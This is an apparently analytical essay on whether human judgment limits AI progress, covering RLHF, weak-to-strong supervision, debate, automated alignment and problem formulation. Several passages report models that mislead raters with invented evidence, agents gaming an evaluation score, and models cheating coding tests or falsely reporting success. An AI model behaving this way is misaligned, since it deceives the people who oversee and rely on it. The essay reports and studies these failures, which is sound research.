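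Over-optimisation makes results worse once training passes the peak, but developers can stop there, and the peak is not a fixed ceiling. Gao and colleagues found that it was higher when reward models were larger or trained on more comparisons. They also optimised language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. Both peaked at almost the same distance from their starting points. The larger model gained less from optimisation but still performed better overall, so the fixed reward model did not hold it to the smaller model's level.

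How quickly does the peak rise with more human feedback? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive an upper limit on the gain:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the spread in the quality of the answers, K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that the developers allow, M is the number of comparisons and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a prompt. In the simplified setting behind the formula, comparisons provide information only about the answers they include. M comparisons include at most 2M answers, and the expected quality of the best of N draws from a bell curve grows roughly with the square root of log N.

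The limit given by the formula has no fixed ceiling, but it rises extremely slowly as comparisons are added. If every answer is relevant, doubling the limit that 10,000 comparisons allow would take about 80 quadrillion comparisons. Developers can also use the formula to decide when to stop. K should grow in step with log(pM), because a smaller allowance wastes information and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

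Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain closely followed the square root of log M for reward models of three sizes. For the smallest, log M fitted almost as well. Both curves grow slowly and have no fixed limit. The trend persisted when they added noise that reversed 33.6% of the labels, although the fit was somewhat looser.

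These results favour slower progress over a fixed limit, but only for a reward model's errors in predicting what raters prefer. More comparisons reduce those errors. The results don't show what happens when raters misjudge what is good, because both studies treated the gold model's preferences as correct. The labels were also reversed at random, so the reversals had no consistent bias. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences for later work.

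### When training persuades the raters

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied raters' own mistakes. They used two tasks with known answers so they could compare what people approved with what was correct. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. People had three minutes to judge each answer, during which they could consult the passage, and ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run.

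The researchers tried two reward models for the question-answering task, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbots. For programming, the raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests. RLHF raised people's approval in all three cases, by between 6.0 and 14.3 percentage points, but barely changed how often the models were correct.

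| Task and reward | Raters' error rate before RLHF | Raters' error rate after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judgments of arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, reward from general preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, reward from two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% |

In the first row, raters ended up doing worse than chance. When both the original and the trained model were wrong, raters accepted 41.0% of the original's answers and 65.1% of the trained model's. The trained models invented or cherry-picked evidence and made consistent arguments for false conclusions. Their programs were harder to read and had fewer of the errors people usually look for, so some passed every test the raters wrote but failed on other inputs.

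Of these experiments, this one is the clearest evidence for the training version, because extra training taught the models something that raters rewarded and nobody wanted. But the result is old and comes from models with only 7 billion parameters. It also doesn't show a limit of human judgment, since people could tell right answers from wrong ones when they had long enough. The correct answers to the reading questions came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. Giving the same raters more time might have produced a better model.

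Ord suspects that the problem persists in current models. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview with Robert Wiblin, he argues that models produce answers that users will find convincing. As models get better at avoiding mistakes that users can detect, their answers may be getting vaguer and harder to refute rather than more accurate. Ord offers this as an impression from using the models. Testing it would require comparing users' approval with correctness, as Wen and colleagues did.

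### One curve or two

If human judgment limits what models learn, progress should be slower on tasks without a reliable verifier. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports no such difference so far. *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic essay published on 4 June 2026 that Fortune (2026) credits to Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, calls a stall in progress unlikely. It argues that every capability the company can measure, including code quality and success on open-ended tasks, "has so far followed the same curve".

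The essay reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. It also describes a test of research judgment. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed various Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the tested model or the researcher had the better idea. The best model available in November 2025 won 51% of the time, and the best in April 2026 won 64%.

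Anthropic calls a task open-ended when the engineer doesn't know in advance what the answer looks like. Such tasks are not necessarily hard to check. In the essay's example, an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the setting responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. A working fix is good evidence of success, regardless of how people judge the reasoning behind it.

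The test of research judgment is closer to the disputed kind of task. Because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, the 64% does not show that the model has better judgment than researchers in general. The increase from 51% is more informative, since all the models were tested on the same moments. It suggests that models were still improving at this kind of judgment in 2026, at least as judged by a model with the benefit of hindsight. The essay concedes that more data and computing power might not be able to produce the judgment of a great researcher.

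Ord took a different view in the interview with Wiblin, recorded four weeks after the essay appeared. Ord argues that recent leaps in capability are concentrated in tasks with verifiable rewards because a model can attempt these tasks repeatedly, check the answers and reinforce whatever worked. Most other skills lack this loop, and there is little theory of how a system would become superhuman at them. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* likewise predicts that AI will be much smarter at verifiable tasks. On this view, progress on tasks without a verifier follows a separate curve, which may level off at a lower point.

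In Ord's example, an AI would have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafés before it learned to run one at a profit. But a café's accounts show quite reliably whether it makes a profit. The skill is hard to learn by trial and error because each attempt takes time and money. We could therefore learn little about human judgment from a lower curve for running cafés, because even perfect judges would have to wait for the accounts unless they could predict the profit from the plan.

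A model trained without a reliable verifier can also level off below one trained with it and still be more accurate than its trainers. In the example of the 1,000 scientific findings, suppose the raters guess on the 200 unclear cases and make random mistakes on 15% of the other 800. Each rater is then wrong 22% of the time on average. A model that learns from enough of their labels can avoid the random mistakes and be wrong only 10% of the time, less than half the raters' error rate. A model trained with a reliable verifier might make no errors at all.

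Training can also leave a model below its trainers' level. If trainers reward answers that persuade them after three minutes of reading, the model may learn to produce arguments that the same people would reject after an hour.

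## The case that models can surpass their supervisors

A model can make fewer mistakes than the people who train it, because training on many labels cancels out the raters' random slips. The case that models can far surpass their supervisors rests on three other possibilities: a strong model may already understand what its supervisors are trying to teach, AI assistants may help people judge work they could not judge alone, and developers may find signals that make the supervisors unnecessary.

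### Averaging out errors

Say five raters answer the same yes-or-no question, and each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are, and the chance of that is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

With 25 raters of the same quality, it is about 0.98.

If five raters are each right 70% of the time and all make the same mistakes, their majority is also right only 70% of the time. In most groups, the raters' mistakes overlap only partly. Suppose all the raters get the same fifth of the questions wrong and each is right 87.5% of the time on the rest. Each is still right 70% of the time overall, but the majority of five is right 79% of the time, and adding more raters cannot raise that above 80%. Voting lowers accuracy on questions that most people get wrong. If each rater has a 40% chance of being right, the majority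 of five has a 32% chance.

So a developer who knows only that raters are 70% accurate can't tell how much averaging their judgments will help. Knowing how often the raters agree isn't enough either, because they agree both when they all know the answer and when the same thing misleads them all.

Models can also be trained on a vote among their own answers. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) describes methods that sample many answers from a model and reward the most common one, or that reward the model for answers it is confident in. Its own method also has the model write the questions. None of these methods needs human labels. Because every sample comes from the same model, though, voting filters out occasional errors but not consistent ones, which training then reinforces. *Research on Superalignment Should Advance Now* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2025) warns that when models train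 on their own output, errors can accumulate from round to round and the output can narrow towards what was already most common.

Open-ended tasks such as writing research proposals have no most common answer to reward, because two proposals are almost never the same. A vote on which proposal is better may only measure the voters' preferences.

### Strong students and weak supervisors

Averaging cannot remove an error that all the supervisors share, but a student that knows more than they do might. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this with models in both roles, as a stand-in for people who supervise a model more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on correct labels for a task and had it label new examples, mistakes included. A much stronger model then learned from those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the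 strong model on correct labels. Their measure, *performance gap recovered* (PGR), is

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (fully supervised strong model − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the fully supervised model 80%, the student has recovered half the gap, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means that the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that it does as well as the fully supervised model.

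The student might learn to copy the mistakes, since the training rewards copying. Burns and colleagues hoped for more because a model that can write complicated code probably has some internal representation of whether code does what the user asked. If so, the labels only have to indicate that this concept is the one wanted, rather than teach it, and labels with many errors may be good enough for that.

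They used models from the GPT-4 family that differed by up to seven orders of magnitude in training computation.

| Task | PGR with simple training | Effect of a larger student on PGR |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets (ethics, common sense, sentiment and others) | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles (finding the best first move) | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when the two models are close in size | Falls |
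| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Little benefit |

Students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting, which counts against the fixed-level claim about training. The exception is chess with the weakest supervisors, where accuracy stayed roughly flat regardless of student size. This looks like a supervision ceiling, but a removable one, since results improved when each model trained a slightly larger one in a chain. On the language tasks, the researchers added a term to the training objective that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%.

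The worst results came from predicting preferences, the task closest to judging open-ended work. But these models are old, and researchers have since revisited that task.

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models from the Llama and Qwen families, with supervisors of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and students of 8 billion. They used six preference datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. With simple training, the student beat its supervisor on the dataset it was trained on in 9 of 12 cases. On related datasets with different prompts and annotators, it did so in 22 of 24 cases, though some margins were tiny.

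Le and colleagues stress how fragile the gains are. On the unfamiliar datasets, simply trained students fell an average of 6.37 percentage points short of the fully supervised standard. Only 1.15 of those points came from the weak supervision. The rest remained even when the strong model had learned from correct labels, so most of the shortfall came from moving from one set of preferences to another. A penalty for drifting too far from the original model's internal representations cut the part due to weak supervision from 1.15 points to 0.23, but one student was still 2.61 points below its supervisor on an unfamiliar dataset.

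### Doing without labels

If the labels only point to a concept that the model already has, perhaps it can find the concept without them. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed an algorithm that starts from about eight examples with random labels, then adds and revises labels one at a time to increase

score = α × (how well the model predicts each label from the others) − (number of contradictions)

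where α sets the balance between the two parts. When all the labels follow a single concept that the model knows, such as truth, each is easy to predict from the rest. The second part rules out trivial solutions, such as calling every answer true, because two different answers to the same sum can't both be right.

Training on these labels worked as well as training on correct ones for spotting common misconceptions and checking school mathematics. Models are much better than people at telling which of two blog posts a man wrote, and on that task the method reached 80% accuracy, against 60% for human annotators. The method also beat training on human labels at predicting which of two answers is more helpful and harmless. However, each human label used in training came from one person, while the "correct" label in the test was the majority view of four. The result therefore shows that the method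 predicted a group's opinion better than training on individuals' labels did. It doesn't show that the method is better than people at identifying helpful answers.

The researchers then used the method to train a reward model, and used that model to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average the assistant matched one trained on Anthropic's production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding. The scores came from the reward model for Claude 4 Opus, so the comparison depends on what that model rewards. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) applied the same method to moral judgments, and its reward model was 71.3–75.4% accurate, close to the accuracy of one trained on human labels.

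People still decided what to ask for. Wen, Ankner and colleagues showed how much this matters with an invented reader who likes only poems that mention the sun. When they told the model to judge which of two poems was better, it matched the reader's preferences no better than chance, because its concept of a good poem doesn't involve the sun. A laboratory with an unusual view of what makes a research proposal worthwhile would have the same problem.

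A model may also settle on the wrong concept. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested unsupervised elicitation methods on data in which some feature other than truth stood out, and all of them performed worse. Combining several predictors helped only partly. What people tend to believe could well be such a feature, since models learn from human writing. A model that tracked those beliefs instead of truth would reproduce the errors that the method was meant to avoid, and without correct labels, people might not notice.

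In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise one with 4 billion in predicting chat preferences, and measured how much of the performance gap between them could be recovered. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, including one without labels, and recovered at most 23%. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five days proposing and testing ideas, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%.

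The agents had help that a real supervisor of a superhuman model could not give. They could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a PGR calculated from the correct labels each time. Some exploited this by changing a single prediction to see whether the score rose, or by keeping whichever random starting point did best. But not all of the gain came from cheating, since the best method also worked on mathematics and code with only its settings retuned. A second method worked on mathematics but failed on code. When the researchers tried one of the leading ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it improved the score by 0.5 points, which is within the noise.

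Calculating a PGR requires correct labels, which research proposals don't have. Wen, Qiu and colleagues themselves conclude that the bottleneck is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can safely optimise.

### Helping people judge

Jan Leike, who later worked with both Burns and Wen on the experiments above, built a research programme on the fact that judging work is usually easier than producing it. In an older talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he pointed out that choosing a smartphone is far easier than building one, and that checking a reported bug is easier than finding it. There are exceptions. For instance, signing your own name is easier than telling whether someone else's signature is genuine.

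If the principle holds, a model can find possible flaws and leave people to confirm them. Leike reported an experiment in which people found more flaws in a summary when they read model-written critiques of it, though the effect was fairly small. In theory, people could repeat the method by training an assistant on tasks they can judge alone, using it to judge harder tasks, training a better assistant on those, and so on. Leike thought the main difficulty was knowing when to trust the assistant, because at each step it does work that nobody can check directly. A model might even learn to recognise which tasks are harder than any that people check.

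Critiques help only with flaws that become obvious once someone points them out. A reviewer can easily confirm that a proposal's sample is too small, but confirming that its question isn't worth three years of work takes the same judgment as assessing the proposal itself.

In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers, so a judge who can't assess an answer can at least see which argument holds up to criticism. Kim and colleagues tested this on reading and science questions, with one model defending the correct answer, another defending a wrong one, and a third judging. GPT-4o was the stronger model and GPT-4 Turbo was the weaker one.

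| Defends the correct answer | Defends a wrong answer | Accuracy with GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Accuracy with GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4 Turbo | 67.47% | 74.37% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o | 60.31% | 57.35% |

Kim and colleagues conclude from the first row that a stronger judge matters more than a stronger debater. The second row is evidence against this, since the stronger judge did slightly worse when the stronger model was arguing for the wrong answer. GPT-4o may find GPT-4o's arguments more convincing, which would explain both rows. Kim and colleagues list such self-preference as a known weakness of models that assess their own output. The judges in the table were all models, so the figures don't show how well people would have judged.

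Another approach splits a hard judgment into easier ones. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, accept that this helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but doubt that it removes the need for judgment. In alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, someone assessing whether a new model is safe might have to decide how relevant an experiment on a different, deliberately flawed model is. Experts could disagree about even this one part of the assessment.

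Recent results are discouraging. In the study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, training the strong model to write critiques for the weak one was among four methods that recovered at most 23% of the gap. In January 2026 Leike wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that Anthropic had made little progress on hard "fuzzy" tasks, which lack clear criteria of success, even though assisted judging of such tasks had been a focus of its research for much of 2025. Leike's best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which Anthropic had correct labels don't benefit from reasoning, so methods that help a judge reason don't improve its judgments. If so, the poor results may be due more to the available test tasks than to assisted judging, and whether it works on a task like choosing a research direction is still unknown.

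### Replacing the judge

Developers who cannot improve human judgment enough can look for another source of reward. The alternatives differ in how much human judgment they remove.

People exercise judgment once, when they write a rubric, and a model can then use it to grade any number of outputs. An expert might spend a week on a rubric but only three minutes rating each answer, so the rubric may reflect better judgment than the ratings it replaces. For areas of research with no measure of progress, Leike proposes writing a rubric, letting models optimise for it, and refining it until it is hard enough to cheat that the models produce something interesting. But each refinement depends on somebody noticing that work with a high score is not actually good. Human judgment is needed less often but matters more, and any blind spot the rubric's author has will affect every grade.

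A model that judges without a rubric gets its standards from its own training. In notes on training models for subjective tasks, anruigu (2026) imagines one model writing memes while a second learns alongside it and decides which are funny. The judge begins to favour absurdity and random coincidences of words, because the writer can produce these easily and the judge can score them consistently. Before long, the two models agree perfectly on memes that no person finds funny. anruigu suggests retraining the models from time to time on examples of what people laugh at, which reintroduces human judgment.

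Poor grading can teach models to misbehave, as well as failing to teach them taste. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* argues that current models misbehave mainly because of how developers grade hard-to-check tasks in training. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures from developers' own reports in spring 2026. Given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. A grader that can't tell finished work from work that only looks finished would teach this behaviour, although these figures alone don't show that grading caused it.

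Scoring a model on real-world outcomes involves less human judgment than scoring it with any rubric. A drug trial shows whether patients recover, whatever reviewers thought of the proposal. But for research in general, somebody has to decide which outcome counts. *TastyBench* measures the quality of research by how quickly a paper gathers citations. It finds that leading models are quite bad at predicting this from summaries, and cautions that citations may be a flawed proxy. A citation also records another researcher's opinion, so a model trained to earn citations would still be learning from human judgment, though that judgment would come later and from more people.

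Perhaps models could learn judgment from tasks that a program can check, and then apply it elsewhere. That would keep human raters out of training altogether, and some people in the field expect it to happen as developers train on a wider range of checkable tasks. Bowkis and colleagues are sceptical. The fact that models write well, for example, is no evidence that skill spreads from mathematics, because people can judge writing fairly reliably and developers train on those judgments directly. In *Where and What to Reward?*, small models trained with a verifier levelled off in open-ended performance, which supports this scepticism. But models clearly improved on Anthropic's test of research judgment between November 2025 and April 2026, though nobody has shown which part of their training produced the improvement.

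Even if a model trained on proofs became good at choosing research questions, someone would have to assess its choices to find out. Bowkis and colleagues see two possible solutions, a theory of generalisation good enough to predict whether such skills will transfer or a better way to evaluate the work, but neither exists yet.

### When models make the same mistakes

Votes among models, model judges and AI-written critiques are all much less useful if models tend to make the same mistakes. Jacob Pfau, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, raised this objection in a comment on Leike's post and repeated it in a LessWrong discussion of automated alignment research. Pfau argues that individual scientists often judge badly, but science corrects itself because independent groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. That protection would be gone if one model, or a few closely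 related ones, did most of the research.

The errors would also be hard to isolate. When a model writes code for an experiment, it decides what to plot and which patterns to mention. Each decision takes some judgment, and there are too many to check them all. Pfau expects such errors to become more common as models move beyond work that has human examples, because their training will then rely more on people's preferences.

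There is some evidence that models share weaknesses. *CritICL* (2026) sorted models' failures into types and compared how common each type was in small and large models of the same family. The rank correlation was 0.91 for Qwen models and 0.88 for Llama models, so the most common types of failure were largely the same in small and large models. This does not establish Pfau's claim, because two models can both be prone to careless arithmetic and still make errors on different questions, in which case a vote would catch many of the errors. The comparison also covers only models from the same family.

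Pfau and three other researchers wrote *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, which develops the objection at length. It describes ten papers that each suggest a new model is safe, and that all depend on the same unproven theory of how models behave. To illustrate the problem with made-up numbers, suppose the model is as likely to be safe as not, and each paper is certain to give a reassuring result if the model is safe and 50% likely to if it isn't. If the papers are independent, ten reassuring results leave about a 0.1% chance that the model is unsafe. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, in which case all ten papers would be reassuring whether or not the model is safe. The chance that the model is unsafe rises to about 9%, even though no paper contains a mistake that a reviewer could point to.

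Human researchers share assumptions too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect worse from models. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers catch. Models also make mistakes that people would not think to look for, such as giving a test file a name from which the model being tested can infer what is going on. And they can produce research much faster than anyone can read it.

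Leike replied to Pfau that people will keep checking the important results for some time, and can instruct models to avoid a shared error once they have found it. Leike also thinks that most of the small judgments probably don't matter much, and that developers can collect examples of good judgment from human researchers doing the same work. But the first answer applies only to errors that people notice, and Pfau is worried about errors they miss.

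A better reply is that experimental results don't depend on what the researchers, or their models, assume. Bowkis and colleagues themselves give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists thought light travelled. This error was very widely shared, but physicists abandoned it after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith is hopeful about automating empirical work for a similar reason, that people have a good record of evaluating ordinary science. Automated empirical research could then help with the conceptual questions that are harder to evaluate.

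Bowkis and colleagues answer that alignment may not allow this kind of correction, because a mistaken safety assessment could lead developers to release a dangerous model before anyone discovers the mistake. This problem is serious wherever the first failure is unacceptable, but it matters much less for a product idea or a new teaching method, which people can try on a small scale and drop if it fails. Shared errors also limit what developers gain by adding more models of the same kind, but the next model could still make fewer of these errors.

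## Who formulates the problems

Better judges do little to help a laboratory that has asked the wrong question. Whether people must supply the questions, concepts and criteria of success is a separate dispute, and the answer depends on how much of the problem still has to be formulated.

The least demanding job is to select a known problem from a list. Sharpening a problem is harder, because somebody has to turn a broad interest, such as when the numbers in a certain family equal zero, into a statement that is either true or false. Somebody may also pose a problem that nobody has posed before. Sometimes the existing concepts are inadequate, and somebody has to introduce a new one. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (Gangloff, 2026) gives the example of equations of the fifth degree. By 1824 Abel had shown that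 no general formula built from arithmetic and roots solves them all, but some of them do have such solutions, and nobody knew why. Galois explained it, which no list of solved examples could have done, by associating each equation with a group, a new kind of mathematical object.

Models already select problems. In *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026), researchers gave Gemini 2,649 open conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences and asked it to pick 500 that were non-trivial, interesting, not famous and suited to automated proof. Claude Fable 5 later settled 44 of a random 100 of these in Lean, with a budget of $200 per conjecture. People still wrote the selection criteria, though a sentence was enough. The quality of the choices is less clear. For 47% of the conjectures, the encyclopedia lists no literature on the sequence, and Adamczewski calls their significance uncertain.

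### A survey of information theory

Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *From Formulation to Articulation*, classify recent AI-assisted results in information theory, the mathematics of communication and data compression. Part of their scheme concerns where the question came from:

- **F-0, human-formulated.** People give the system a specific theorem, conjecture or construction problem, and its task is to find a solution.
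- **F-1, AI-refined.** People supply a field, a broad goal or a first question, and the system proposes a conjecture, subproblem or reformulation that materially changes the direction of the research.
- **F-2, AI-originated.** People give only broad guidance about the field. The system identifies a question and explains why it is new and important before anyone decides to pursue it.

A system does not reach F-2 by restating a question, producing a close variant of it or finding reasons for its importance afterwards.

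The survey covers 24 results from 23 works, nearly all preprints from before 25 October 2026, and every result is F-0. The models still often contributed a great deal. In one case, the researcher chose a problem about storing data across several computers, and GPT-6 Astra proposed arguments, produced exact certificates for the computations and drafted the paper.

Tian and Narayanan caution that this finding describes their sample, not a limit on what AI systems might formulate. They found the cases through an AI-assisted search and call them illustrative. Even in a random sample of 24, finding no exceptions would be compatible with a true exception rate of up to about 12%.

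It is also easier to document a human origin than a machine one. A conjecture published ten years ago is plainly human-formulated. To establish F-2, readers need a record of what people first told the system and what it answered. For 11 of the 24 results, the public accounts did not even describe how the researchers had used the model to find the solution. Tian and Narayanan add that authors may not want to disclose that a question came from a machine. The profession's norms could strengthen that reluctance. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) quotes the Leiden Declaration, a set of recommendations endorsed by the International Mathematical Union. The declaration reserves credit for humans, though it also asks authors to disclose their tools.

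### Old questions, new proofs

People mostly give models problems they already care about. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) traces AI's greatest mathematical successes to questions Paul Erdős asked in the mid-twentieth century, including the unit distance conjecture of 1946, to which an OpenAI model found a counterexample in May 2026. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists AI-generated work on four of the Millennium Prize Problems, including the Riemann hypothesis of 1859. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI announced 372 results on open problems, almost all of them from a single agent with a single prompt.

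An open problem is one that somebody has already posed, so a list of solved open problems will always show human formulation, even if models are excellent at posing questions. Definitions of an interesting problem can have the same bias. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the mathematician Daniel Litt counts a conjecture as mildly interesting if someone has stated it in print and at least one person was really interested in it, so a model's new question cannot qualify until people take it up.

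*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) corrects for a different bias, the tendency to report only successes, by drawing 200 conjectures at random from a dataset. GPT models proposed proofs or counterexamples for 125 of them, and 84% of these passed review by a language model. Random sampling is a good way to measure how often models can settle existing conjectures, but it cannot show whether the models would have thought of those conjectures themselves.

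The famous proofs help separate the hypothesis's two halves, problem-setting and judgment. When Lean checks the proofs, any remaining human limit must come mainly from the questions people ask. On these problems, that limit was very weak. Erdős posed the unit distance problem without being able to solve it, and it was still worth giving to a machine 80 years later. Someone who could never prove the Riemann hypothesis can ask for a proof in one sentence. People's ability to ask questions therefore restricts results much less than the fixed-level claim suggests, at least while there are good questions left to give to AI.

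Willison (2026) quotes a September warning from Tao that AI is mining the stock of good, fruitful open problems in a non-renewable way. Tao adds that even a rumour that somebody is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it, which gives researchers a reason to keep promising directions to themselves. If the stock shrinks and people stop sharing, a shortage of questions could limit what AI achieves, even where checking is automatic.

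Mathematical problems are also unusually well specified. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis settles what counts as success, whereas a request for a valuable research direction leaves most of that undecided. Lean checks only correctness. Tao points out that nobody may understand a verified proof of a major result well enough to explain it, and he regards building new theories as a separate activity at least as important as solving problems. The models' solutions in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* also varied significantly in what they contributed to mathematics. The proofs therefore show that human questions need not limit results when the questions are precise, but they are much weaker evidence about tasks where part of the work is deciding what to aim for.

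### Concepts that come from people

Cao and Yang argue that human frames limit what AI discovers, and they focus mainly on new concepts. They describe two gaps between current systems and open-ended intelligence. The *vocabulary gap* is the difficulty of inventing concepts and keeping them for reuse, instead of recombining the ones people supplied. The *verifier gap* is the difficulty of telling whether a new concept is worth keeping when its value lies in problems that nobody can state yet.

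Cao and Yang illustrate the vocabulary gap by imagining a model that has never seen any mathematics and is shown five apples, seven chairs and three people. They ask whether it would come up with the concept of number and reuse it elsewhere. They answer that no current system does this, but they report no experiment. Existing models are hard to test this way because their training data already contains nearly every concept that people have written about.

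They also propose a formal test. A new concept has to repay its own cost across a family of problems:

length of the concept + total length of solutions that use it < total length of solutions without it

Suppose ten programs each take 100 symbols, and a new function of 60 symbols shortens each to 40. The total falls from 1,000 symbols to 460, so the function is worth adding. It would save nothing for a single program, since 60 + 40 = 100. The second condition is that the concept must let the system solve some problems it could not solve before with the same search budget.

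The two conditions do not fit together as written. Cao and Yang assign infinite length to any solution the system cannot find. If the system could not solve one of the problems without the concept, the right-hand side is infinite, so the inequality holds however long the concept is, provided that every problem becomes solvable with it. If one problem remains unsolved, the inequality fails however useful the concept is for the others. Comparing lengths only on problems the system can solve both with and without the concept would fix this.

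Some programs already pass a test of this kind. DreamCoder writes short programs to solve a set of tasks, looks for fragments that recur in its solutions, and stores them in a library as new functions. On later tasks, these functions make once-long solutions short enough to find. Cao and Yang accept DreamCoder and a similar system, Stitch, as partial counterexamples, but reply that such systems work only in narrow formal languages and that people supply the tasks and the evaluator.

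Cao and Yang make the same distinction in a four-level ladder of autonomy. Ordinary assistants, which answer directly, are at the bottom. Systems on the second level, such as AlphaEvolve, keep improving candidate programs against a fixed evaluator. DreamCoder is on the third level because it extends its own vocabulary. A system on the fourth level would also decide which problems are worth pursuing and revise its standards as its concepts changed. Cao and Yang know of no clear example of such a system.

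DreamCoder is strong evidence against the idea that machines cannot form concepts at all. It leaves standing the narrower claim that nobody has built a system that can recognise a valuable concept without being told which tasks it should help with. An older program shows why appearances are a poor guide to whether a system can do this. Douglas Lenat's Automated Mathematician changed small programs at random and seemed to discover one mathematical concept after another. Lenat later concluded that much of this success came from the programming language, in which random changes often happened to produce meaningful mathematics.

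Gangloff distinguishes searching for an object of a known type from conceiving a new type. AlphaEvolve searches for a set, a sequence or some other construction of a kind that the problem statement names. Alan Turing had to see that a clerk following a rulebook could become a mathematical object before there were any candidate definitions of computation to compare. Gangloff thinks that more searching will not lead current systems to conceive new types, but calls this a bet, which would prove wrong if a system proposed a new category of object that later proved valuable.

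The best-known results of mid-2026 are at least consistent with the bet. Schneier divides them into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*. But the mathematician Timothy Gowers says models can also prove difficult statements, as quoted in The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*. Both assessments date from August, before the much larger releases of the autumn.

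It is too early to expect a confirmed example of a real new concept from an AI model. Gangloff suggests that such a concept will turn out to be short and widely reused, while a counterexample tends to be long and specific to its problem, but people can tell them apart only in hindsight. Kolmogorov and Sinai brought entropy from physics into the study of abstract dynamical systems in 1958 and 1959, and Ornstein proved in 1970 that it completely classifies one important family of them. On a similar timescale, the value of a concept from a 2026 model might not be clear until the late 2030s.

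### Problems that models write

Models can already produce training problems in quantity. *FrontierSmith* (He, Mang and colleagues, 2026) started with programming-contest problems that have known efficient solutions and had a model alter them until they no longer did. The model could change the goal, restrict the permitted outputs or allow more general inputs. For example, connecting every point in a network at the lowest total cost is easy, but finding the best solution becomes intractable for large networks if each point may have only a few links.

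The researchers chose among the altered problems by measuring *idea divergence*, the chance that two independent solutions use different strategies. A model wrote several solutions to each problem, and a model judge compared them in pairs. Six solutions make 15 pairs, so if the judge finds different strategies in 10 of them, the divergence is 0.67. Agents then wrote test inputs and a scoring program for the problems with the highest divergence. The program can, for example, measure improvement over a simple baseline. If the baseline schedule takes 100 minutes, one that takes 80 scores 0.2.

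Training on 200 of these problems raised the scores of two Qwen models on FrontierCS, a benchmark of open-ended programming, by 8.82 and 12.12 points. Scores were 5.24 points higher than with training on ordinary contest problems, and leaving out the divergence filter lowered them by 2.05 points. He and colleagues report gains comparable to those from human-curated problems.

As with UI-Mate, people designed the process instead of writing the problems, though here the tasks were open-ended. They designed the three kinds of alteration, the filter and the benchmarks. Divergence shows only that a problem can be approached in several ways, not that anyone has a reason to solve it.

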